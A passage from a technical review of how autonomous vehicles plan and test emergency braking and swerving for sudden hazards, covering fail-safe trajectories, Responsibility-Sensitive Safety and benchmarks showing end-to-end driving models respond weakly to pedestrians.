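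The probabilities influence how much the vehicle slows down, but they need not determine whether it can stop. In the general method that Zheng and colleagues describe, every branch must satisfy the safety constraints, however unlikely it is. In the example, this requires at least 0.43 m/s² of braking in the first second, even if there is only a 1% chance that the pedestrian will continue. *CoPlanner* (2025), a learned planner with the same shared-then-branching structure, instead takes an equal-weight average over the futures it generates, so several good futures can outweigh a bad one unless its penalty is very large.

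The pedestrian's intention may also take longer than a second to become clear. *RACP* assumes that the other road user's intention is clear by the branching time. *Reachability-Based Contingency Planning against Multi-Modal Predictions with Branch MPC* (2025) calculates how long the vehicle can postpone the decision and still reach every branch. In the example, a vehicle that keeps its speed can wait 0.93 seconds, and one that brakes at 2 m/s² can wait 1.38 seconds. If the pedestrian is still hesitating after that, the vehicle has to treat her as if she will cross.

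*Contingency Games for Multi-Agent Interaction* (2023) shows how the shared part of a branching plan changes with the evidence. In its simulation, a robot has to pass behind a jaywalking pedestrian who may go either way. When the robot is unsure which way she will go, it plans to inch forward at first, leaning toward the path that suits her more likely direction. If the branching time is set to the end of the plan, a single sequence of actions has to work for both directions.

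A contingency planner protects only against the futures it includes. If a pedestrian steps into the road, drops her phone and turns back, her movements may not match any branch. The plan also ends after a few seconds, and a vehicle that has not collided by then could already be in an inevitable collision state. Zheng and colleagues therefore require each branch to end in a state from which the vehicle can stay safe indefinitely.

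### Fail-safe trajectories

In *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, Pek and Althoff account for every legal movement of other road users instead of a few likely ones. Their software sits between the ordinary planner and the vehicle's controls. The ordinary planner can use any method, including a neural network, and can optimize for comfort and the most likely behavior of others. The vehicle carries out the planner's plan only if a verified emergency maneuver can follow it.

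The cycle works like this:

1. **Predict.** For each road user, the software calculates all the places that person or vehicle could legally occupy at each moment over the next few seconds.
2. **Find the last safe moment.** It works out how far the vehicle can follow the intended plan before it loses its last escape.
3. **Plan the escape.** It attaches an emergency maneuver, called a fail-safe trajectory, at that moment. The maneuver must end in a state that the vehicle can keep safe indefinitely, such as standing still in a suitable place.
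4. **Verify.** It checks that the combined path doesn't overlap with any of the places from step 1.
5. **Drive or fall back.** If the check succeeds, the vehicle starts on the new plan. If it fails, the vehicle continues with the last verified plan, including its emergency maneuver.

This can be proved by induction to keep the vehicle safe. The vehicle starts at a standstill, which is safe. Each new plan it adopts includes an escape. If the software can't verify the next plan, the old escape still works, because it allowed for everything that other road users could legally have done in the meantime.

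In *An Online Verification Framework for Motion Planning of Self-driving Vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff have the vehicle store its latest escape maneuver in a separate, redundant memory, so the vehicle can still carry it out if the main computer fails.

For the escape itself, Pek and Althoff's software first checks whether braking alone is enough, since passengers tend to prefer it. If not, it calculates the sideways acceleration needed to reach the next lane:

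$$a_{\text{eva}} = \frac{2\,(d_{\text{eva}} - |v_{\text{lat}}|\,t)}{(t - \delta_{\text{steer}})^2}$$

Here $d_{\text{eva}}$ is the distance to move aside, $v_{\text{lat}}$ is the vehicle's current sideways speed, $t$ is the time until it could reach the obstacle and $\delta_{\text{steer}}$ is the steering delay. To move 3.5 m in 1.5 seconds with a delay of 0.3 seconds, the vehicle needs a sideways acceleration of 4.9 m/s². If the tires can provide 8 m/s² in total, this leaves up to 6.4 m/s² for braking. Pek and Althoff leave the choice of whether to steer left or right to another method.

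### What the vehicle assumes about others

If the software assumed that other road users could do anything, the area they might occupy would soon cover the whole road. Pek and colleagues therefore assume that each road user accelerates no harder than a set limit, stops accelerating at a set speed, doesn't reverse in a lane, and changes lanes only into one with the same direction of travel. If a road user breaks one of these rules, the software drops that assumption for them and makes a new prediction.

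The numerical limits assumed for pedestrians matter as much as the rules. In the BMW tests described below, the model assumed that pedestrians would move no faster than 2 m/s and accelerate at no more than 0.6 m/s². The runner in Esquer and colleagues' simulations moved at 2.2 m/s, above the assumed maximum. At 0.6 m/s², someone standing at the curb could move only 0.3 m in the first second, and anyone who reached a normal walking speed of 1.4 m/s in that time would exceed the acceleration limit. The software can drop the assumption after a pedestrian violates it, but by then the vehicle may no longer have the distance it needs to avoid a collision.

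### Tests of fail-safe trajectories

Pek and Althoff ran 127 driving tests with a BMW 7 Series without a collision. In one, they replaced the ordinary planner with a "malicious" one that chose random speeds and weaved from side to side. The BMW drove toward a foam car at about 10 m/s without reacting, then followed its fail-safe trajectory and stopped just in front of it. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the BMW swerved onto the shoulder.

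A third test used a foam pedestrian at the edge of the lane. The software simulated the pedestrian walking into the road at 1.5 m/s, and the researchers timed its first step so that the BMW would have to swerve. The BMW swerved into the left lane at 12.2 m/s, then stopped.

They had also limited braking to 4 m/s² while allowing 8 m/s² sideways. With the 0.3-second delays they used, a car travelling at 12.2 m/s has to start braking 1.8 seconds before it would hit a stationary obstacle, but can start swerving a full lane as late as 1.2 seconds before. If it could brake at 8 m/s², it could start braking 1.1 seconds before impact, slightly later than it would have to swerve. The test shows that the car can carry out a verified swerve, but a car with full brakes might not have needed one.

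To find out how often the system would intervene in ordinary traffic, Pek and Althoff recorded human drivers on a 17 km route near Munich and ran the checks on the recordings afterwards. In the drive with the most interventions, the software made 6,157 checks and failed to verify a safe plan in 101 of them, or 1.64%. The researchers examined each one:

| Cause | Checks | Was the intervention justified? |
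|---|---|---|
| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 26 | Yes |
| High uncertainty about the surroundings | 18 | Yes |
| Pedestrian suddenly entered the road | 3 | Yes |
| Software lacked right-of-way rules | 33 | No |
| Solver failed to find an existing solution | 14 | No |
| Another vehicle left the mapped area | 7 | No |

The drives took 23 minutes on average, so the 54 unjustified interventions amount to roughly 12 seconds of driving. The longest lasted 1.75 seconds and would have slowed the car by about 30%. The researchers think passengers would hardly notice this, but a driver close behind might. Most of the unjustified interventions came from missing right-of-way rules, which engineers could add.

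*Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents* (2020) also tested a deliberately bad planner, using recorded urban traffic. The vehicle followed only safe paths even when its ordinary planner ignored other road users.

### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

A simpler approach sets a minimum distance and a required response when the gap falls below it. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2017) proposes Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which turns the legal duty of care into formulas. RSS starts from five rules: don't hit someone from behind, don't cut in recklessly, don't insist on your right of way, be careful where visibility is limited, and avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

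For a car following another, the minimum safe distance is

$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a_{\text{acc}}\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + \rho\,a_{\text{acc}})^2}{2a_{\text{own}}} - \frac{v_f^2}{2a_{\text{front}}}$$

or zero if this is negative. The rear car travels at $v_r$ and the front car at $v_f$. In the worst case, the front car brakes at $a_{\text{front}}$ while the rear car accelerates at $a_{\text{acc}}$ during its response time $\rho$ and then brakes at $a_{\text{own}}$. The formula subtracts the front car's stopping distance from the rear car's.

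Suppose both cars travel at 50 km/h, with a response time of 0.5 seconds, an acceleration of 2 m/s², braking of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car. The rear car needs 25.7 m to stop and the front car 12.1 m, so the safe distance is 13.6 m. It changes a great deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 13.6 m |
| Rear car brakes at only 4 m/s² | 22.8 m |
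| Response time of 1 second | 23.9 m |
| Front car could stop instantly | 25.7 m |

If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car may not accelerate harder than the assumed limit during the response time. After that, it must brake at 6 m/s² or more until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is standing still, it must not set off. A car that follows this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car doesn't reverse or brake harder than assumed. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used a theorem prover to prove both this guarantee and the rule's optimality for motion along the road.

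The car can calculate its response to each nearby car separately and then obey the strictest limit. This keeps the computation small even in dense traffic.

### When a swerve breaks the sideways rule

RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. It assumes that two cars accelerate toward each other during the response time and then brake sideways until neither is moving toward the other. They must start far enough apart to leave a small gap at the end. RSS treats a situation as dangerous only if the cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways.

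Suppose an automated vehicle is on a street with two lanes in the same direction. A pedestrian steps out ahead, and another car is alongside the vehicle on its left, 1.8 m away. The next car ahead in the left lane is far off, so a lane change would satisfy the rule about the distance ahead. Assume a response time of 0.5 seconds, sideways acceleration of up to 1 m/s², sideways braking of 2 m/s² and a final gap of 0.2 m.

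While both cars drive straight, the required sideways distance is about 0.6 m, well below the actual gap. If the vehicle swerves left at 1 m/s², it reaches a sideways speed of 1 m/s after moving half a meter. The required distance is then 1.6 m, but the gap is only 1.3 m. Because the cars are side by side, they were already too close along the road. Now they are also too close sideways, so the situation is dangerous and the vehicle must stop moving left.

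This also limits the duty to avoid a crash. If another road user has failed to respond properly, RSS requires the vehicle to take evasive action, but only if the maneuver is "legal". A legal maneuver avoids the collision if the other road user carries on as before, ends in a situation that is no longer dangerous, begins with accelerations consistent with the vehicle's required response to everyone else, and stays within the model's acceleration limits. The vehicle therefore can't swerve toward the cyclist to protect the pedestrian, even if a planner that weighs the risks might choose to.

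The acceleration limit would also make the swerve too slow, even with an empty lane beside the vehicle. At 1 m/s², moving 1.3 m sideways to pass the pedestrian takes 1.6 seconds, but in the street scene the vehicle would reach her in 1.44 seconds. Raising both sideways limits to 5 m/s² would allow a faster swerve, but it would also raise the required sideways distance between two cars driving straight to 2.7 m, more than the 1.8 m between cars in neighboring lanes. An emergency swerve probably needs different limits from ordinary driving.

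### Does preparing for the worst make driving too cautious?

Zheng and colleagues warn that worst-case methods can cause the "frozen robot problem", in which a robot stops because it finds no path that is safe against every movement others might make. *The Safety Shell* (2023) compared RSS in simulation with a design that switches between several independent driving channels. The RSS system braked at 8 m/s² when it intervened, and it couldn't continue in the two tests where an object stayed in front of the vehicle. The switching design, with three channels, kept driving more often and braked that hard in only one test, at speeds above 10 m/s.

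Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept a trade-off between safety and traffic flow. If cars had to assume that the car in front could stop instantly, they would have to treat it as a stationary obstacle, and traffic couldn't flow normally. They want regulators to set reasonable limits on the braking that cars must assume. In Pek and Althoff's approach, only the emergency maneuver has to be safe in the worst case. The vehicle can follow an ordinary, efficient plan until the last moment when that maneuver still works, and it can try again to verify the plan in every cycle.

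*SafetyNet* (2021) tested a learned planner with a rule-based fallback layer. The layer replaced the planner's path if, for example, it left the drivable surface or met another road user's predicted path. In simulation, collisions fell by 95%, close calls by 40% and uncomfortable braking by 92%, but overly passive driving rose by 29.5%. That trade-off seems worthwhile, although a planner that crashed less often to begin with would gain less from the layer.

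### When perception fails or others break the rules

Verifying an escape accounts only for what the vehicle has detected. Pek and Althoff assume that the sensors detect every obstacle as soon as it enters their field of view. Misclassifying a road user is also dangerous, because the prediction uses a different motion model for each type. In Tempe, Uber's system detected the woman early but repeatedly changed its classification of her. *MTBF Model for AVs* (2022) uses data from German highways to calculate that keeping collisions to one in a million hours requires a perception error rate below $10^{-5}$.

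*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) argues that no single sensing system has to meet such a target on its own. If two systems each fail once in 10,000 hours and their failures are independent, multiplying the rates gives one joint failure in 100 million hours. But heavy rain or low sun can affect both at once. If 1% of each system's failures also disable the other, they fail together about once in a million hours, roughly a hundred times as often as independent systems would.

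More sensors can also mean more false alarms. If any one of three sensors can trigger braking, the probability of braking needlessly triples, according to Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation “Now. Next. Beyond”*, an account of a 2025 talk by Shashua.

A vehicle can also prepare a fallback for perception failures. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) describes a method that maintains a path to states where the vehicle can stay safe without fully knowing its own position and motion. In simulation, the monitor sometimes triggered the fallback when the vehicle would have been safe without it, and the method cannot return to normal driving afterwards.

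Wrong assumptions about grip or other people's behavior can also invalidate the guarantee. In the car-following example, if the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s² instead of the assumed 8 m/s², it stops 2.2 m sooner than the rear car allowed for. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 19 km/h. Pek and Althoff criticize RSS for assuming that others follow common-sense rules, but their guarantee depends on others behaving legally too. They call it a guarantee that the vehicle won't cause a crash, so it would not cover a crash caused by another car running a red light.

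Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that nobody can guarantee a vehicle will never be in a crash. A car surrounded by traffic on a highway can't stop its neighbors from steering into it, and it could avoid that situation only by staying in the parking lot. The duty they give the vehicle to take evasive action reduces the danger from other people's mistakes, as does Pek and colleagues' practice of dropping an assumption once someone breaks it. Neither helps if the first sign of a mistake comes when it is too late to avoid the collision by braking or steering.

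### Safety layers in deployed vehicles

Waymo uses a separate layer to check plans before its robotaxis carry them out. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI for Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes an onboard validation layer that verifies the paths produced by the company's generative driving model. In August, Waymo (2026) added that this layer is independent, also uses AI and monitors every proposed path, and called the design "non-negotiable" for safely expanding driverless service. In Axios's *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026), Srikanth Thirumalai, who leads Waymo's onboard software, said that even the best AI models still hallucinate, and that a vehicle can't reload and try again as a chatbot user can.

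Because the layer uses AI, its approval isn't a mathematical proof like Pek and Althoff's. The layer may cope better with situations that nobody has written rules for, but if it learned from the same data as the driving model, the two could make the same mistake.

In Mobileye's Primary-Guardian-Fallback design, a guardian checks the primary system's output and switches to the fallback if it finds a problem, so at least two of the three parts have to fail before the whole system does. aeemobility's *New safety architecture for autonomous driving* summarizes Mobileye's two safety principles. The system must fail no more often than human drivers do, and it must not take unreasonable risks, with the developer disclosing which risks it considers unreasonable.

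## How end-to-end driving models respond to sudden hazards

An end-to-end driving model is a neural network that maps sensor data directly to a planned trajectory, so engineers can't point to the step that selected braking. By contrast, a planner that scores maneuvers or optimizes a path compares braking with steering explicitly.

The trajectory is a list of future positions, often two per second for the next four seconds. The spacing of the points sets the speed, and their direction sets the path. At a steady 50 km/h, points half a second apart are 6.9 m apart. To brake to a stop at 8 m/s², the model has to space them 5.9, 3.9, 1.9 and 0.2 m apart. To swerve, it has to bend the row of points to one side. A separate controller converts the points into steering, throttle and braking.

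End-to-end driving models produce a trajectory in different ways. *Pseudo-Expert Regularized Offline RL for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Noguchi and Yamamoto, 2025) describes a model that picks one of 4,096 complete trajectories, obtained by grouping recorded human drives. AutoVLA assembles a trajectory from ten short pieces. ReCogDrive and NVIDIA's Alpamayo start from random noise and refine it into a trajectory in several steps, so they can generate different plans for the same scene.

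### Why the training data contain few emergencies

Most of these models learn by imitating recorded human driving, which rarely includes emergency maneuvers. Seyam, Wiederer and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving*, put dangerous interactions at less than 0.03% of driving time, or under two minutes in 100 hours.

Drivers also tend to slow down or change lanes long before a situation becomes critical. Cercola, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Perceives but Doesn't Brake*, searched nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, for frames in which a car was still approaching a stationary obstacle in its path at speed, and found only a handful.

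A driving model can also do well in training without learning much about pedestrians who step into the road, because most recorded driving is straight and keeping the current speed is nearly always right. According to *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026), simple networks that receive only the car's own motion can match recorded trajectories about as closely as models that use cameras.

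### Adding a pedestrian to a recorded scene

*ReactBench-AD* measures how much a sudden obstacle changes a model's plan. It inserts a crossing pedestrian, a standing pedestrian or a stationary car into recorded scenes in which a car was driving at 5 to 40 km/h. It places the object where the car's front bumper would be 0.5, 1, 1.5 or 2 seconds later. Each model plans once with the object and once without it. The images differ only in the object and its shadow, so any change in the plan comes from the object.

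The researchers tested four vision-language-action models, which build on networks that process images and text, and two world-action models, which build on video generators. They counted how many more plans were safe when the model could detect the object than when it planned without it. With the object two seconds ahead, in scenes from the NAVSIM benchmark, the share of safe plans rose by these amounts, in percentage points:

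| Model | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 8.7 | 17.6 | 28.8 |
| Alpamayo 2 | 8.4 | 12.3 | 22.4 |
| AutoVLA | 0.9 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| ReCogDrive | 0.4 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| DriveWAM | 0.1 | 2.1 | 5.6 |
| SimWAM | 0.2 | 0.7 | 2.3 |

At 40 km/h, a car can stop before an object two seconds ahead by braking at only 2.8 m/s², which is fairly gentle. Yet having the pedestrian in view barely helped four of the six models. When a crossing pedestrian appeared, 35% of AutoVLA's plans moved by less than 5 cm on average.

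The Alpamayo models did better on NVIDIA's own recordings, which resemble their training data. The best result for any inserted pedestrian came from Alpamayo 1.5 with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead. Even then, 62% of its plans were unsafe, compared with the 98% that would have been unsafe if it had ignored the pedestrian. With half a second of warning, no model gained more than 0.7 points, although full braking could have prevented most of those collisions.

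Unrealistic images don't seem to explain the failures. An ordinary object detector found 99.3% of the inserted objects. The researchers also took unedited images of real stationary cars and changed only the speed they gave the model. With the car 1.5 seconds ahead, at most 1% of plans from the three models they tested this way were safe, even though braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough.

Both Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually included slowing down or stopping, but most of the plans didn't slow down enough. Alpamayo 1.5 still collided in more than half of the tests when the researchers replaced its explanation with an instruction to stop immediately.

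More training on ordinary driving can make the problem worse. ReCogDrive's benchmark score rose from 84.1 to 90.8 over three training stages, but at speeds below 20 km/h, its gain in safe plans for a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 3.3.

In *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran the opposite experiment on six models, erasing pedestrians from real images. In 787 cases, the plan made without the pedestrian came within a meter of where the pedestrian would be. Restoring the pedestrian produced a clear avoidance response in only 15 of those cases (1.9%). The cars in these recordings were mostly standing still, but the researchers told the models that the cars were moving at 4 or 8 m/s. For models that use several successive images, the images therefore contradicted the stated speed, which may have weakened the response.

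### When the hazard doesn't change the plan

Cercola and colleagues examined Alpamayo 1.5 to find where in the model the response to a hazard fails. They built simulated scenes with an obstacle in the lane and identical scenes without it, then trained a simple classifier on the model's internal image features. Given one scene of each kind, the classifier would pick out the one with the obstacle 99.8% of the time. So the features contained information about the hazard, but 58.1% of the model's plans still ran into the space the obstacle occupied.

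The plans mostly followed the car's recent speed. Removing the record of its past motion shifted the plan forward or backward roughly ten times as far as blanking the cameras did. The cameras influenced steering much more. In another test, the researchers turned a stopped car sideways across the lane. The share of written explanations that called for a stop rose from 10% to 99%, but the planned distance changed by only 0.4 m.

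The evidence from real recordings is weaker. The planned distance correlated with the car's speed (0.65) but not with the distance to the obstacle (0.01). However, most of those obstacles were cars parked at the curb, which the driver didn't need to brake for, so a competent driver's plans might show much the same pattern.

All of these tests are open-loop, which means they score one plan against a fixed scene. A weak response might not matter if the next plan corrected it, so Cercola and colleagues also ran closed-loop tests, in which the plan moves the vehicle and the model replans. When they put a stationary car in the lane in 24 reconstructed drives, the share of runs with a frontal collision rose from about a quarter to about four-fifths, although braking at 1.4 m/s² or less would have been enough to avoid the car.

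A stricter test used a car that was already in the recording. In 24 scenes, this car stopped ahead of the autonomous vehicle, which had to brake. The vehicle slowed by about 2 m/s but still hit the car in 13 of the scenes. When the car kept driving, the vehicle did not hit it.

### Three failures with different remedies

A model can hit a pedestrian because it didn't detect the pedestrian, because it couldn't produce the necessary maneuver, or because what it detected had too little effect on its plan. A collision rate doesn't show which of these failures occurred, and fixing one may not fix the others.

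| Failure | How to test for it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The model doesn't detect the hazard | Look for the hazard in its detections or internal features | Better sensors and more perception training |
| The model can't produce the maneuver | Supply the hazard's exact position during planning and check whether a safe plan results | Add evasive trajectories to the model's possible outputs |
| The model detects the hazard but barely changes its plan | Add or remove only the hazard and compare the plans | Train the planning part on emergencies, or guide it while it plans |

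Missed detections caused few of the collisions that Seyam and colleagues analyzed. They used NeuroNCAP, a closed-loop simulator that reconstructs recorded drives and puts another vehicle on a collision course. A model called DiffusionDrive had detected the other vehicle in 95.9% of its collisions. The researchers counted a vehicle as detected if the model found it at least half the time at distances of 5 to 35 m, so some of these detections may have come late. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) also reports that some textbook planners did better than the learned planner they replaced, which suggests that planning was part of the problem.

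Detection matters more in bad conditions. In *Safe2Drive*, Sahu, Panda and colleagues (2026) tested two models in simulation. SimLingo, which uses only cameras, hit fixed objects on 18% of routes on clear days and 48% on stormy nights. LEAD, which also has lidar and radar, did no worse at night. The extra sensors are a plausible reason for this difference, though the models differ in other ways too.

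A model that chooses from a fixed list of trajectories may have no suitable swerve available. SparseDrive originally had 18 basic trajectories, six each for going left, straight and right. In *CriticalScenes*, Theocharous, Caesar and Zhang (2026) added nine taken from evasive maneuvers and trained the model on 100 generated emergencies. SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP fell from 52.7% to 28.2%. This drop combines the effects of the longer list and the training, and it may overstate the improvement because the researchers chose the training stage with the best closed-loop performance. UniAD, another model trained on the generated emergencies, improved only modestly.

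Reinforcement learning has a similar limit, because it can only strengthen plans that the model already sometimes produces. *ReactBench-AD* used ReCogDrive to generate 32 plans for each of 300 dangerous scenes. Training would have reinforced a safe plan in only 1.3% of the scenes, so such a model first needs examples of what to do.

#### Guiding the plan as the model generates it

Alpamayo 1.5 can produce a stop if something pushes it toward one. Cercola and colleagues showed this by adding a correction to each step in which the model turns noise into a trajectory:

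$$\tau_{\text{next}} = \tau + h\,f(\tau) - \eta\,\nabla E(\tau)$$

Here $\tau$ is the unfinished trajectory, $f(\tau)$ is the direction in which the network would change it on its own, and $h$ is the step size. The penalty $E$ grows mainly when the trajectory continues past the last safe stopping position, which the researchers calculate from the obstacle's position and size. A correction of strength $\eta$ shifts the trajectory in the direction that lowers this penalty, without changing the network.

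When the obstacle's exact position and size were supplied, the share of plans that entered its space fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. In all the remaining cases, the obstacle was 8 m ahead, a distance at which a car or truck left no room to stop. In the 24 closed-loop scenes that required braking, contacts fell from 13 to zero. The guidance was always on in those runs, so they don't test whether the system would use it at the right times.

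A real vehicle has to estimate the obstacle's position. When the researchers estimated it from the model's own image features, the share of intruding plans at new simulated sites fell from 65.0% to 11.7%, compared with 6.0% when they used exact positions. But the estimator failed when they moved it to a different simulator. Even after retraining, it was better at telling a car from an empty road than a stopped car from a moving one. If guidance treated every car ahead as stopped, it would cause constant needless braking.

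#### Training on generated emergencies

Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training that builds the response into the model. For *ReactBench-AD*, the researchers inserted obstacles into a separate set of recordings and calculated the right response to each, in which the car follows its recorded path and brakes evenly, at up to 8 m/s², to stop 1 m before the obstacle. They added scenes with the same objects standing harmlessly beside the path, so that the model wouldn't learn to brake for every inserted object. They also mixed in ordinary driving, and retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that produces the trajectory.

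Averaged over the four warning times, the gain in safe plans rose from 0.5 to 41.4 percentage points. The model's score for ordinary driving barely changed, from 86.2 to 86.0. The model also braked more often for animals, which weren't in the added training scenes. For real stationary cars in unedited images, the short training run raised the share of safe plans from 6.8% to 54.2%, a large improvement that still left almost half of the plans unsafe.

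Seyam and colleagues trained each model on just 50 generated scenes. In each scene, another vehicle drives in a way that exploits a weakness of that model, and a separate calculation finds a maneuver that avoids the collision for the model to learn. They discarded the 15% of scenes in which no maneuver could avoid the collision. Closed-loop collision rates fell from 28.0% to 12.2% for SparseDrive and from 37.5% to 19.2% for DiffusionDrive. DiffusionDrive's rate fell by only 6.7 percentage points when it trained on the scenes made for SparseDrive, so engineers may have to generate new scenes for each model.

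These percentages aren't comparable between papers. For SparseDrive's collision rate in NeuroNCAP before any extra training, Seyam and colleagues reported 28.0%, Theocharous and colleagues 52.7%, and Noguchi and Yamamoto 90.6%. Noguchi and Yamamoto also counted collisions with pedestrians, barriers and road edges, which explains some of the spread. The change in collision rate after training within each paper is more informative than the absolute rates.

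### Can the models learn to swerve?

The fine-tuning targets in ReactBench-AD and the guidance for Alpamayo 1.5 teach or enforce only braking. Evidence on swerving is more limited. Theocharous and colleagues included 39 training scenes in which the right response was to swerve around a vehicle ahead, but an overall collision rate doesn't show how well the model learned to do this.

Noguchi and Yamamoto trained two versions of one model on different sets of simulated drives. When approaching a stationary car, the version whose data included random maneuvers swerved around it, while the version trained on slightly disturbed ordinary driving stopped behind it. Across 20 dangerous scenes, the swerving version crashed in 74.7% of runs and the stopping version in 29.9%. Swerving may not explain the higher crash rate, since the first version often failed to react at all, as when a scooter cut across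 its path and it kept going and hit the scooter.

An emergency swerve also requires choosing the correct side. In one simulated scene from *BEVLM* (2026), a car approaches on the wrong side of the road. The baseline model reacts late and steers into the opposing lane, while the improved model moves into the free lane on the right. One scene isn't enough to tell how reliably the improved model makes this choice.

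Moving sideways can also look safer than it is. Cercola and colleagues compared Alpamayo 1.5 with VaVAM, a model that tends to move sideways. VaVAM's single plans entered the obstacle's space much less often than Alpamayo's, but in closed loop the two models collided equally often, and VaVAM left the road in most runs.

Some tests hide how well a model steers. Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Comfortably Stuck* that the standard controller in Bench2Drive, a popular closed-loop benchmark, can replace the model's steering with steering toward the next point on the route. This can suppress a swerve around an obstacle or correct a model that steers badly. When the researchers turned the replacement off on ten test routes, the driving score of one model, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8, while the score of another, VAD, hardly changed.

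End-to-end models can be unreliable at steering even without an emergency. *LaWanle* (2026) tested leading models on ordinary turns in closed loop. The models completed 36% of the turns on average, and the best completed 68%. A model that can't reliably make a planned turn is unlikely to handle a last-second swerve well.

### Research models and vehicles on the road

Newer closed-loop tests with pedestrians also show weak responses. Sahu and colleagues tested LEAD and SimLingo on ten jaywalking routes. LEAD collided on seven and SimLingo on five. In one stormy night scene, a child was visible to LEAD's cameras for 1.2 seconds before impact. LEAD alternated between braking and accelerating and hit the child at 21 km/h. The child was visible to SimLingo for 0.65 seconds, and it hit the child at 36 km/h.

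*Controllable and Photorealistic Pedestrian Risky Motion Generation for End-to-End Driving Safety Evaluation* (2026) tested seven models with pedestrians who moved dangerously. The models' average score fell from 88.8 to 47.4, but they stayed on the road almost as well as before. Most of the loss came from collisions, close calls and the unfinished routes that followed.

These are research models, and many of the tests leave out the independent safety layers that deployed vehicles use. The results therefore don't show how often a robotaxi would fail. Adding a few rules also doesn't guarantee a large improvement. *Guarded Latent TransFuser with a Risk-Aware Decision Layer* (2026) reports that safeguards reduced the number of scenes with incidents from 103 to 90. A rule meant to keep the car on the road acted in only 27 of 113 cases where the car left the road, mostly because the model's own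 map didn't show the road's edge.

Some of these models are also hard to use in traffic because they take too long to compute a plan. In Cercola and colleagues' tests, Alpamayo 1.5 took 2.3 seconds to produce a new set of six plans, and guidance added only 0.004 seconds. With that delay, even a perfect plan would arrive too late to avoid hitting the pedestrian in the street scene.

*SWIFT* reports that the stronger world-action models take 340 to 790 milliseconds per decision. Its own design reduces this to about 110 milliseconds by running a large video model in the background and passing the newest images through a small, fast network. The video model's output is one to two seconds old when the planner uses it, so the response to a pedestrian who has just stepped out depends on the small network.

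## Testing evasive decisions in simulation and on the track

As the widely differing results for SparseDrive show, a collision rate depends heavily on which tests the researchers choose and how they score them.

### Building and scoring a test

Engineers start with a scenario, such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind a van. They vary the autonomous vehicle's speed, the distance at which the pedestrian appears, the road's grip and the free space beside the vehicle. For each combination, they calculate whether any maneuver could avoid the collision. Then they run the system and score what it does.

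The table describes a vehicle travelling at 50 km/h and a pedestrian who stops in the middle of its path. It uses the Bosch braking figures, including 0.2 seconds for detection. For the swerve, it assumes a lateral acceleration of 7 m/s² after a further 0.1 seconds of steering delay.

| Pedestrian appears at | Full braking | Moving 1.3 m aside | Avoidable with free space beside the vehicle? | Avoidable without it? |
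|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 m | Stops in time | Possible | Yes | Yes |
| 14 m | Hits her at 24 km/h | Possible | Yes, by steering | No |
| 8 m | Hits her at 45 km/h | Too late | No | No |

Friction also affects whether braking or steering can avoid a collision. With half the grip, a vehicle that starts braking 20 m from the pedestrian hits them at about 28 km/h, so only steering can avoid the collision.

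Unavoidable collisions are still worth testing, because a vehicle that brakes hard does less harm than one that doesn't. But they should have their own score. If a third of the tests involve unavoidable collisions, even a perfect system avoids only 67% of collisions, and adding more of these tests, such as those at 8 m, would lower that percentage.

Four measures cover most of what matters:

- The avoidance rate is the share of avoidable collisions that the system avoids. Many researchers divide by all tests instead.
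- The impact speed is the speed at which the vehicle hits something. An average can cover only the crashes, or all tests with avoided crashes counted as zero.
- New conflicts are tests in which the maneuver endangers someone who would otherwise have been safe, for example by forcing a cyclist to brake hard.
- Needless interventions are emergency maneuvers with no real hazard. Engineers can count them only if they also test harmless scenes.

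A system that swerves can do well on avoidance rate and impact speed while endangering other people. Suppose that in 100 tests, braking can avoid 50 collisions and swerving can avoid another 30. If the next lane is always empty, a system that only brakes scores 50% and a system that can also swerve scores 80%. On a real street, the next lane might be occupied a third of the time, so a system that doesn't check that lane would make 10 of its 30 swerves into an occupied one. A test that records only contact with the pedestrian would count all 10 as avoided collisions with an impact speed of zero.

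### 1,880 simulations of a T-junction

Arab, Khaleghi and Aslansefat (2026), in *Risk Assessments for Evasive Emergency Maneuvers in Autonomous Vehicles*, simulate a truck that pulls out at a T-junction and blocks the road. The approaching vehicle has to stop, steer through the remaining gap, or hit the truck as gently as possible. The researchers derive their tests from a hazard analysis:

1. They list the hazards and rank the possible losses on seven levels, from an annoyed customer to a death.
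2. They look for unsafe control actions. The system might fail to swerve, swerve when there is no hazard, swerve at the wrong time, or end the maneuver too early or too late.
3. They build a state machine that links the hazards to the losses. It moves from normal driving to assessing an obstacle, and then to an imminent collision if the risk is high. From there, the vehicle either completes an evasive maneuver and recovers, or fails and starts a post-crash response.
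4. They generate simulations that exercise these changes of state, so engineers can trace each test back to a hazard.

In each simulation, a planner builds a tree of possible paths from the vehicle's current position. Some paths are meant to get past the truck, and others to stop or soften the impact. The vehicle can swerve normally or drift, which means sliding deliberately to move sideways.

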